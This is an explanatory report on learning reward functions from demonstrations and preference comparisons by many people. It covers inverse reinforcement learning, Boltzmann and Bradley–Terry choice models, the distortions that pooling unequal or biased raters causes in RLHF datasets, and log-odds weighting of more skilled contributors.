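# Inferring what people value from demonstrators of unequal skill and shared bias

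## How a reward function is inferred from many people's choices

A reward function assigns each state, action or outcome a number for how good it is for the people concerned. Reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, starts from such a function and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total reward. Writing the function is often the hard part. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might award +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for each action that does the opposite. That rule leaves out the distance to the cars ahead and behind, and correcting each such omission requires another term and more tuning.

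The alternative is to infer the reward function from what people do or say. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers it from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of actions, such as a driver's route across a city. Preference learning infers it from comparisons, which are people's statements of which of two options is better. People who give demonstrations are demonstrators, people who make comparisons are raters, and "contributor" covers both. The data usually come from many contributors, and the usual practice is pooling, which means fitting one reward function to everyone's data as if one person had produced it.

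### Markov decision processes

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward.

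In a simple example, a park is laid out as two rows of three squares. A visitor enters at the bottom left and wants to reach the gate at the bottom right. The square between them is a flower bed. The six squares are the states, the actions are steps up, down, left and right, every step succeeds, and γ is 1. Each step has a reward of −1, treading on the flowers adds a further −4, and reaching the gate adds 10. Walking straight across takes two steps and gives a total reward of 10 − 2 − 4 = 4. Going round by the top row takes four steps and gives 10 − 4 = 6, so an optimal visitor goes round.

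IRL runs this reasoning backwards. An observer sees the detour but not the visitor's reward function. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and the detour adds 2 steps, an optimal visitor who takes it must assign a penalty of at least 2 to trampling the flowers. A penalty of 3 explains the walk as well as a penalty of 400. A reward function that is zero everywhere also explains it, because every route is then optimal.

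### From demonstrations to a reward function

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace a version of this problem in control theory to Rudolf Kalman, who posed the "inverse optimal control" problem in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first formulation for MDPs. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out the full set of reward functions that would make it optimal. Because that set is large and the behaviour gives no basis for choosing within it, they proposed a heuristic. They pick the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which a standard linear program can find.

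Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that changing the scale of all rewards never changes the optimal policy. Other differences between reward functions do change it, though perhaps only in states that no demonstrator visited.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that comes close to an expert's performance even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. It assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, meaning measurable properties of behaviour such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. A policy whose expected feature totals equal the expert's then earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. This is enough to copy a good driver, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know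 what a poor driver was trying to do, because a policy that matches a poor driver's feature totals performs just as poorly.

Real demonstrators are rarely optimal, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method that allows for this. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the same feature totals, and the method uses the one with the highest entropy, which favors particular routes only as far as the totals require. Under that distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(reward of the route). If the park has only its two sensible routes, worth 6 and 4, the visitor goes round with probability exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(4)), or 88%. The model therefore allows for a visitor who sometimes tramples the flowers.

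The inferred reward depends on whether the model applies randomness to whole routes or to each junction. Ziebart and colleagues considered three equally good routes from A to B. Their model gives each route a third of the probability. A rival model that applies the exponential rule separately at each junction gives one route 50% and the other two 25% each. An observer who sees drivers split evenly three ways would therefore infer different rewards under the two models. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring reward from behaviour always requires a behavioural model, and that most algorithms use one of three: perfect optimality, the Boltzmann rule described below, or maximum causal entropy, which extends Ziebart's approach to settings where actions have uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer describe the demonstrator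 in this last model as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising, which lets the algorithm account for poor actions as random mistakes.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks they recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving, which they split into about 13,000 trips across a network of over 300,000 road segments. On trips held back from training, the routes the model rated most likely matched the real ones for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a rule based on expected travel times. The model used a single set of weights for all 25 drivers, which they called the drivers' "collective utility function", so it could not represent differences in how well each driver knew the city.

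### From comparisons to a reward function

Demonstrations provide no direct evidence about situations that demonstrators avoid. Comparisons can provide it because a researcher can ask about any pair of options, although answering takes more mental effort from the rater. Asking the park visitor to choose between ten extra steps and a trampled flower bed would narrow the range of reward functions consistent with the walk.

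Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, also uses comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first train a language model to imitate answers that people wrote. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developers fit a reward model, a network that scores each answer, to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it close to its earlier behaviour.

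Researchers normally relate rewards to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in use since 1952. In this model, the probability that a rater prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 100 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, not its absolute level.

The Boltzmann choice model adds a parameter for reliability. With r(A) for the reward of option A, a rater with precision β prefers A to B with probability

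P(A over B) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))] = σ(β [r(A) − r(B)]),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. A rater with β = 1 who faces a reward gap of 0.5 picks the better option 62% of the time, and with a gap of 3 the figure is 95%. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the choices approach perfect reliability. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, concede that the model misses many features of human decisions. They credit its popularity to one property that it gets right, namely that people err more often when the options are close.

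In the formula, β and the reward gap appear only as a product, so a rater with β = 6 and a gap of 0.5 has the same choice probabilities as a rater with β = 1 and a gap of 3. An observer therefore cannot tell from a single rater's choices whether that rater is reliable with mild preferences or unreliable with strong ones.

### What pooling assumes

Suppose that a dataset holds many comparisons, and that in comparison n the rater preferred option wₙ to option lₙ. The standard method picks the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable, by maximising the log-likelihood

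log L(r) = Σₙ log σ(β [r(wₙ) − r(lₙ)]).

This expression has no term for who made comparison n, so every contributor has the same r and the same β. Liu and colleagues call this the assumption of homogeneous feedback. Dropping it means using a separate rᵢ and βᵢ for each contributor i, which multiplies the number of unknowns. Pooled IRL makes the same assumption but uses the probabilities of whole routes instead of single choices.

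Pooling choices from raters of unequal skill can distort the inferred reward function even when everybody values the same things. Suppose two raters share one reward function and make equally many comparisons, but one has β = 3 and the other has β = 0, which means choosing at random. When the true gap between two options is 1, they pick the better one 95% and 50% of the time, or 73% overall, and a pooled fit with β = 1 puts the gap at 0.98. When the true gap is 2, the overall rate rises only to 75% and the fitted gap to 1.09. However large the true gap becomes, the fitted one never passes 1.10. The pooled reward function still ranks the options correctly, but it gives nearly the same gap for a moderate improvement as for an enormous one. This matters when a system must weigh a small chance of serious harm against a likely minor benefit. The problem is general. Freedman and colleagues cite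 a 2025 proof by Shirali and co-authors that no single Boltzmann model can represent a mixture of different ones.

### How far real contributors differ

Freedman and colleagues note that three early RLHF projects, led by Stiennon, Bai and Ouyang, assumed a single source of feedback even though they reported that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Two people choosing at random would disagree 50% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest breakdown, for comparisons between summaries of texts. Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research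 using human feedback* (2023) cites a lower agreement rate of 60% for researchers in an earlier project by Ziegler and co-authors.

The pooled model predicts that people will disagree, so disagreement on this scale does not by itself refute it. If every rater independently picks the better summary 83% of the time, two raters agree in 72% of cases, and the majority of three agrees with a fourth in about 78%. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to what equal skill and independent errors would produce. They also found that leaving out the raters with poorer agreement rates did not help. For that task, a single β may have been a fair approximation.

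Later datasets fit the assumption of shared preferences less well. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had released only combined ones. In MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of answers, raters took opposite sides on 39% of pairs, excluding ties and cases where all the preferences were slight. The figure for HelpSteer2 was 24%, and its published version had already excluded samples with high disagreement. The researchers judged that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters on which people can reasonably differ, such as length, complexity or how to read a vague prompt. When they trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the labels, the models predicted similar reward gaps for contested pairs and for pairs where raters agreed. A system trained on such scores would therefore learn a firm preference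 even where people disagreed.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* by checking whether each rater was consistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. A model that gives everyone the same β and treats errors as random can't represent a group of especially unreliable raters or errors that lean in a particular direction.

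In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, and a method that keeps only the top answer would discard the others. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between two answers would hide. The 79% figure is not evidence that people divide into camps, because participants approved 65% of all the answers they saw, and about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test if those approvals had been scattered at random.

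Many datasets cannot show where people disagree, because only one person judged each prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists two well-known examples, HH (169,352 comparisons) and PRISM (27,172). The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

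Demonstrations also vary, and the differences in skill are often obvious. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) cites two collections of recordings of people controlling robots. RoboTurk drew on 54 operators, and Robomimic sorts its operators into six types by proficiency. Standard imitation methods nevertheless treat all the recordings as equally good.

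A disagreement rate alone can't separate slips from biases or from real differences in values. Even when people want the same things, pooling their choices leaves two problems. First, some contributors may choose more reliably than others. Their choices should presumably count for more, but someone has to decide how much more and on what evidence. Second, contributors may all be wrong in the same way. Suppose snow hides the flower bed, and visitors who would gladly have spared the flowers all walk straight across. Their choices agree, and no visitor looks less skilled than the rest. A reward function fitted to the pooled choices would therefore assign no penalty to trampling flowers, and recording a thousand more visitors would only increase confidence in that mistaken result.

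## Noise, bias and different values

Two visitors who take different routes through the park may differ in care, in knowledge or in how much they mind trampled flowers. To keep these apart, write uᵢ(x) for the reward that person i acts on when weighing option x:

uᵢ(x) = v(x) + dᵢ(x) + b(x) + eᵢ(x).

Common value v is the average, over the people concerned, of how good the option is for each of them. Personal value dᵢ is the amount by which person i's own values depart from that average. Shared bias b is the average error that people make in judging the option, and individual bias eᵢ is the amount by which person i's error departs from it. Personal values therefore average to zero across people, and so do individual biases. The person then chooses with precision βᵢ:

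P(i picks A over B) = σ(βᵢ [uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)]).

In the park, the detour was worth 6 and the straight walk 4, so a visitor with β = 1 took the detour 88% of the time. Suppose four other visitors each take it only 62% of the time. The first has the usual values but a β of 0.25. The second minds trampled flowers 1.5 points less than most people do. The third minds them as much as anyone but thinks the detour is 1.5 steps longer than it is. The fourth visits when light snow makes the damage look 1.5 points less bad to everybody. An observer who records only this choice can't distinguish between the four visitors.

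An aggregator should keep common value, remove both shared and individual bias, and discount the randomness that comes from low precision. Whether it should keep personal value depends on its purpose. An assistant that serves one person needs v + dᵢ for that person, while a system that must follow one policy for everybody may average people's rewards, which cancels the personal values. Averaging over many people also cancels the individual biases but leaves the shared bias, so the result is v + b.

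Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, similarly divide the variation in human labels into item difficulty, annotator bias, situational noise and what they call relational alignment. Their framework allows either one truth for all annotators or a separate truth for each. The Boltzmann model needs no separate term for difficulty, because a hard comparison is one with a small reward gap.

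### Where value ends and bias begins

The equation doesn't specify which parts of uᵢ are values and which are errors, and behaviour alone can't determine this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns the reward function into actions. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would be compatible with that behaviour, because some planner would produce the behaviour from it. One such planner ignores the reward function and always does what the person does. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, since absurd pairs of planner and reward function like this are simpler than the sensible pair. They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what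 counts as an error. People often agree about who is being irrational, and they take this as a sign that people already share some of these assumptions.

This report uses a common normative assumption that a term is a bias if the person would disown it after learning the relevant facts and thinking calmly. Applying this assumption gives fairly clear answers in some cases and awkward ones in others.

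*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. The person's choices are regular, so their precision is high, and a model can predict them well while getting the person's values wrong. If the wish to quit would survive reflection, the pull of the next cigarette is a bias. Psychologists often model such a pull as hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay. With delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person prefers to wait the extra day. If most people discount this way, the bias is largely shared.

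Evans and colleagues built this kind of temptation into an inference method. In one simulation, the data were three outings on which a diner went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. The method assigned a 59% probability to the diner preferring the cafe, whereas a model without temptation would infer a preference for donuts. They also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe, followed by a route that either ended at the donut shop or made a detour around it. People rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for the first route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the detour. The method's inferences are therefore much like people's, but this shows only that the method and people share a normative assumption. The assumption would be wrong about a smoker who talks of quitting only to placate a doctor, because the smoking is unbiased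 and the talk is misleading.

A person who acts on a false belief may still be reasoning well. Someone who walks to a noodle shop, unaware that it has closed, has a biased estimate of the action's reward, even though their reward for each outcome is sound. An observer who models the false belief separately can recover the person's taste for noodles, while one who ignores it may conclude that the person values walking to a closed shop. Often the observer can't be sure which belief to model. Evans and colleagues point out that a diner might take the same roundabout route to avoid a donut shop or to get noodles, not knowing that the noodle shop is closed.

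A strong chess player who loses to a child on purpose is playing skillfully, because the player values the child's pleasure above the result and losing convincingly takes skill. An observer whose reward function covers only wins and losses would wrongly rate the player as incompetent and give the player's other choices too little weight. Watching the player face an adult would correct this, but the games against the child can't, because their record would be the same if the player wanted to win but reliably picked the wrong moves.

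### The dispute over disagreement

Two traditions in labelling research make opposite assumptions about these terms. Dawid and Skene (1979) considered several clinicians who record facts about the same patients. They assumed that each patient has one true answer and treated every departure from it as the clinician's error, which amounts to setting dᵢ to zero. This let them estimate the answers and the error rates together. Aroyo and Welty (2015) disputed the idea that each item has one correct label, arguing that disagreement carries information about the item and the people. Davani and co-authors (2022) put this into practice with models that predict each annotator's labels separately instead of the majority's.

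*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) observes that most existing work treats label variation as either signal or noise, but does not itself assign variation to either category in advance. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines annotation errors as labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, and argues for keeping genuine variation, which comes from ambiguity and subjectivity. These examples of error are all lapses or accidents. A dataset curator who looks only for lapses would miss a careful rater who prefers a confident falsehood because it sounds right, and would keep that rater's choice as a legitimate point of view.

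Methods that try to respect both traditions can still mistake errors for differences in values. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to filter out noisy labels while preserving systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, its model recovered the truth better than traditional aggregation did. But if one group is systematically mistaken, the model would presumably preserve its errors as disagreement. *Learning From Diverse Experts* takes a comparable approach to demonstrations. It infers a reward with several components for each expert, attributes the differences between experts to different priorities among those components, and penalises differences in the underlying rewards. That suits experts who are all competent, but the method might interpret a clumsy driver's late braking as a preference.

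How much disagreement comes from error can partly be measured. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues sorted the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by cause. They developed ten categories from 100 disagreements in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new disagreements from each and agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

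| What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes or made-up content in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
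| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Outright mistakes in the answers account for a minority of cases, which counts against treating all disagreement as error. But the categories describe how the two answers differed, not why a rater chose one. Someone who picks the longer answer may want the detail or may be mistaking length for quality. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that annotators tend to choose long answers overall, which could reflect a shared taste or a shared bias. Their figure of over 75% is therefore best read as the share of disagreements that could be about values. Disagreement can also come from prompts with several readings. Two raters with identical values and no biases will disagree if they interpret the prompt as different questions, and the remedy in that case is to make the prompt clearer.

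### Tests that help to tell the cases apart

A researcher who can question contributors again doesn't have to guess what they value from one answer. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no real preference, and they would exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever seems salient, and it calls for better questions and cautious interpretation. A measurement artifact comes from a faulty task or from a rater who misread it. Only the fourth kind, a genuine preference, should serve as an ordinary training signal. Their tests all assume that a genuine preference should come out the same when the researcher measures it in equivalent ways.

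Repeating a question is the simplest way to test whether someone's answer is stable. One analysis of the PRISM dataset found 44 cases in which a person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could strike the same reader as balanced or as evasive. The analysis classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The cases were selected for inconsistency, so these proportions apply only to unstable answers and don't show how common such answers are.

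Repeating a question measures only the product of precision and reward gap. The four park visitors who go round 62% of the time have different reasons for doing so, but each would take different routes on two visits 47% of the time. Asking a range of questions is more informative, because low precision makes answers unstable even where the better option is obvious, while a nearly indifferent person wavers only on close pairs. Without some easy questions, a researcher could mistake indifference for lack of skill.

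Rewording a question can expose a bias that repeating it would not. PluriHarms, another dataset, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it that had the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of 281 cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help in sabotaging a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Such a difference shows that at least one of the ratings is inaccurate, but not which one. The test also misses any bias that doesn't depend on wording.

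Similarly, if a rater favours whichever answer comes first, putting the options in random order turns that bias into noise, which averages out. It doesn't remove a bias towards longer answers, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position.

A fourth check compares a person's answers to different questions about the same value. However, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both could pass every consistency test while judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues, who give this example, suggest interviewing raters about how they read the criteria, or checking statistically whether a question works the same way in different groups.

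The remaining test is to give people relevant information and ask again. If visitors go round after learning that there are flowers under the snow, they had a false belief. If they still walk across, they may care little for flowers, or they may have a bias that information doesn't correct, as smokers who know the risks do. The test can also create errors, because people may change their answer to please whoever informed them. Most importantly, it requires someone who knows what the contributors don't. If the park's staff have forgotten the flower bed too, nobody will mention it. Discussion between raters has the same limit. The researchers in the summarisation project agreed far more often after discussing their comparisons, but the increase alone can't show how often they had corrected a mistake and how often one had simply persuaded the other.

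All of these tests can miss a stable bias. A rater who always mistakes length for quality will give the same answer next month, in either order and under most wordings, and may keep making the mistake after a warning. By these measures, that rater looks better than a thoughtful one who wavers on close calls. Stable bias also makes it harder to interpret the finding that removing inconsistent raters shifts the verdicts on harmfulness. The more consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave higher harm scores on average. They may have seen dangers that the others missed, but a rater who scores everything at 100 is also perfectly consistent, and scores near the top of a scale have less room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

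They also answer the objection that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each rater and item, could account for all this. They reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment, and that a single scale of noisiness would hide the difference between an answer with no information about values and one that is informative under a fixed wording. That seems right, although per-rater parameters would still help with ordinary differences in precision.

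### What pooled training does with a mixture

Most preference datasets are anonymous by the time a developer trains on them, so the developer can't run any of these tests. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They divide people into types, each following the Bradley–Terry model with its own reward function, and reach three results.

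The first is that a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters need not behave like any single one. In a Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between options 1 and 3 must equal the gap between 1 and 2 plus the gap between 2 and 3. Their example is an equal mix of two types of rater, whose rewards for the three options are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). The pooled choices imply a gap of 1.00 between options 1 and 2 and 1.42 between options 2 and 3, which add up to 2.42, but the direct comparison of options 1 and 3 implies a gap of 2.40.

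The discrepancy is small there, but it can be much larger when people differ only in precision. In the earlier example, two raters had the same values, but one was reliable and the other chose at random. Doubling the true gap from 1 to 2 barely raised the fitted gap, which would have doubled with a single rater. A poor fit to the Bradley–Terry model therefore does not prove that people have different values.

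The second result covers the case where the reward function can't fit all the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard training ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. After fitting, each option's predicted win rate against the alternatives in the dataset equals its observed win rate. A higher fitted reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the fitted rewards put the options in the order of their observed win rates. Shirali and colleagues showed that the same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

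They illustrate the consequences with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average reward, but standard training ranks it first because it has the highest Borda count. It beats short with probability σ(1) = 73% among types A and C and σ(−3) = 5% among type B, which averages 50.3%. By symmetry, it also beats long 50.3% of the time, while short and long tie. Type B's strong dislike of medium counts for little because it can't lower the probability of choosing medium below zero.

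The margin is tiny, and it depends on the readers' precision, β. If all the readers had β = 0.5, medium would win only 48% of its comparisons and come last. With β = 2 it would win 59%, even though nobody's values had changed. Differences in β don't change the ranking when everyone has the same values and sees the same mix of pairs, but when values differ, the ranking can depend on precision as well as on values.

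Medium could be the right answer for someone who cared most about the worst-off reader, because it is the only length that gives every type a reward of at least 1. Shirali and colleagues reject that rule because comparisons don't provide the information needed to apply it. Adding 10 to all of type B's and type C's rewards would change none of their choices, but it would make long the best length for the worst-off reader. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. An average still needs a common unit for different people's rewards. Their model gets one by giving every type the same precision, so a rater with mild preferences and a high β would be treated as having strong ones. They add that whether to weight everyone equally is as much a social question as a technical one.

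The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. Shirali and colleagues used answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that a different mix of alternatives could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. More data of the same kind would not remove this dependence.

The third result is that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1 by 0.5, while the other 10% find answer 2 offensive and rate it 10.5 lower. People then choose answer 2 in 56% of comparisons, although its average reward is 0.6 lower. If everybody instead preferred answer 2 by 0.24, people would also choose it in 56% of comparisons, but its average reward would be higher than answer 1's.

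One of the general proofs takes any population, multiplies all its rewards by a large number such as 100, and adds indifferent people until they make up 99% of the total. The average reward stays the same, but nearly every recorded choice is now random. Differences in skill add another problem, because an indifferent person leaves the same record as someone who answers at random whatever their values. Real indifference belongs in the average, but random answers give the aggregator no information about what a person values.

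Finding where people disagree is easier than finding out why. Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tried this on the HH dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one of their models, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The method had detected that something missing from the data influenced the ratings. They call any such influence "hidden context". The term covers irrational choices as well as different values, so a developer can't tell from a wide range of predicted rewards whether to correct the raters' judgments or respect them.

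Knowing only which answers came from the same person helps distinguish a divided population from a uniform one. If each person answered the same question twice, their two answers would match 58% of the time in the divided population above and 51% of the time in the uniform one. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much people differ and correct DPO accordingly.

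They show that if every type answers every question once, a developer with enough data can recover the average exactly by training only on the questions where all the types agree. On those questions, the odds in favour of an option are exp(the sum of the types' reward gaps), so the developer can calculate the average gap. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium texts, this raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The method discards every disagreement, and they prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly must do the same to guarantee the right answer. The method removes neither kind of bias, because a type's errors enter the sum along with its values. If the types differ in precision, the sum becomes Σᵢ βᵢ × gapᵢ, which gives the more precise types more weight whether or not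 the developer intended it.

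## How much weight a more skilled person should get

The weight each person should get can be calculated exactly in a simple case, where contributors share the same values, have no biases and differ only in how often they make mistakes. In this case, the observer knows how often each person makes mistakes, and the errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more or less likely.

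### Yes-or-no questions

Several people answer a question whose correct answer is either yes or no. Before anyone answers, both are equally likely. Person i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is correct. The recorded answers then favour yes over no by the ratio

P(answers | yes) / P(answers | no) = ∏ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over those who said yes × ∏ (1 − pⱼ)/pⱼ over those who said no.

Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum. Everyone who said yes adds their weight to it and everyone who said no subtracts theirs, where the weight is

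wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

If the total is positive, yes is more probable. No other rule can be right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied the problem for people with identical objectives and unequal abilities, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, credit the theorem to Nitzan and Paroush and to a 1979 work by Shapley.

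If one person is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The expert outweighs the other two combined, so the best rule is to always follow the expert. A simple majority is right only 79% of the time, because it lets the two weaker members overrule the expert, and when they do, they are right only one time in five.

The 60% voters outweigh the expert only when all six disagree with the expert, whose weight is 2.20. Five of them have a combined weight of 2.03, and six have 2.43. All six oppose the expert on fewer than one question in a hundred, and even then they are right only 56% of the time. Consulting them therefore raises the accuracy of the best rule only from 90.0% to 90.1%. A simple majority of all seven people is right 79% of the time.

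Weak voters help more when the experts can disagree with each other. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five in which two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. One expert is right 90.0% of the time and a simple majority 87.7%, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under the weighted vote, the two experts decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't.

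In that group, the weights don't need to be exact. Any rule that gives an expert more than 1.5 times a weaker member's weight leads to the same decisions as the log-odds weights, whose ratio is 5.4. An observer with only a rough idea of people's skill could therefore reach the best decision every time. The advantage of log-odds weights is that they work in every group, because each person's weight depends only on that person's accuracy.

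A person's influence does depend on how skilled the others are. Among three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best member outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 65%, the best member's weight is still 0.85, but no member outweighs the other two combined, so a simple majority becomes the best rule, with an accuracy of 72%.

In general, following one expert is best only if the expert outweighs everyone else combined. In a group with an odd number of members, a simple majority is best only if a bare majority made up of the weakest members outweighs the rest. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) found that, under its assumptions, when skill varies at random across a panel, the expert rule is far more likely to be optimal than the majority rule, especially in large panels. A weighted vote may still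 beat both, as it does in the group of five, so the expert rule is not necessarily the best rule for most panels.

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports a result more favorable to majorities. In groups of up to 35, the majority was more likely to be right than the best member when average accuracy was below 55% or above 87%. When average accuracy was between those values, this held only in smaller groups. The calculation assumes that members of larger groups differ less in skill, which favors the majority.

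The formula also covers people who are usually wrong. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so the observer should count that person's vote for the opposite answer. Grofman and colleagues describe a group in which two people are right 80% of the time and a third is always wrong. If all three agree, their answer is wrong. An observer who knew that the third person was always wrong could reverse that person's answer and never err, but this is hard to know.

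Prior knowledge is added to the sum like a vote. If "no" was nine times as likely as "yes" before anyone answered, "no" starts with a lead of ln 9, or 2.20, the same weight as one expert's vote. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the winning answer may need a similar margin. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* combines both adjustments with the advisers' skill in a single rule.

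The weight a group of voters should get depends heavily on whether they judge independently. If the six 60% voters had all repeated what one friend told them, they should together count as one voter, and the expert should outweigh them.

### Weights for graded rewards

In the Boltzmann choice model, a rater who faces a reward gap of g picks the better option with probability σ(βg), so the log-odds weight of their vote is βg. When the gap is 1, the weights equal β, which is 2.20 for the expert in the example and 0.41 for each of the other two raters. When the gap is 0.25, the expert is right only 63% of the time and the others 53%. Their weights shrink to 0.55 and 0.10, but the ratio between them stays the same, so it still takes six weaker raters to outweigh the expert. An observer can therefore decide which of two options is better by weighting each vote in proportion to β, without knowing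 the gap.

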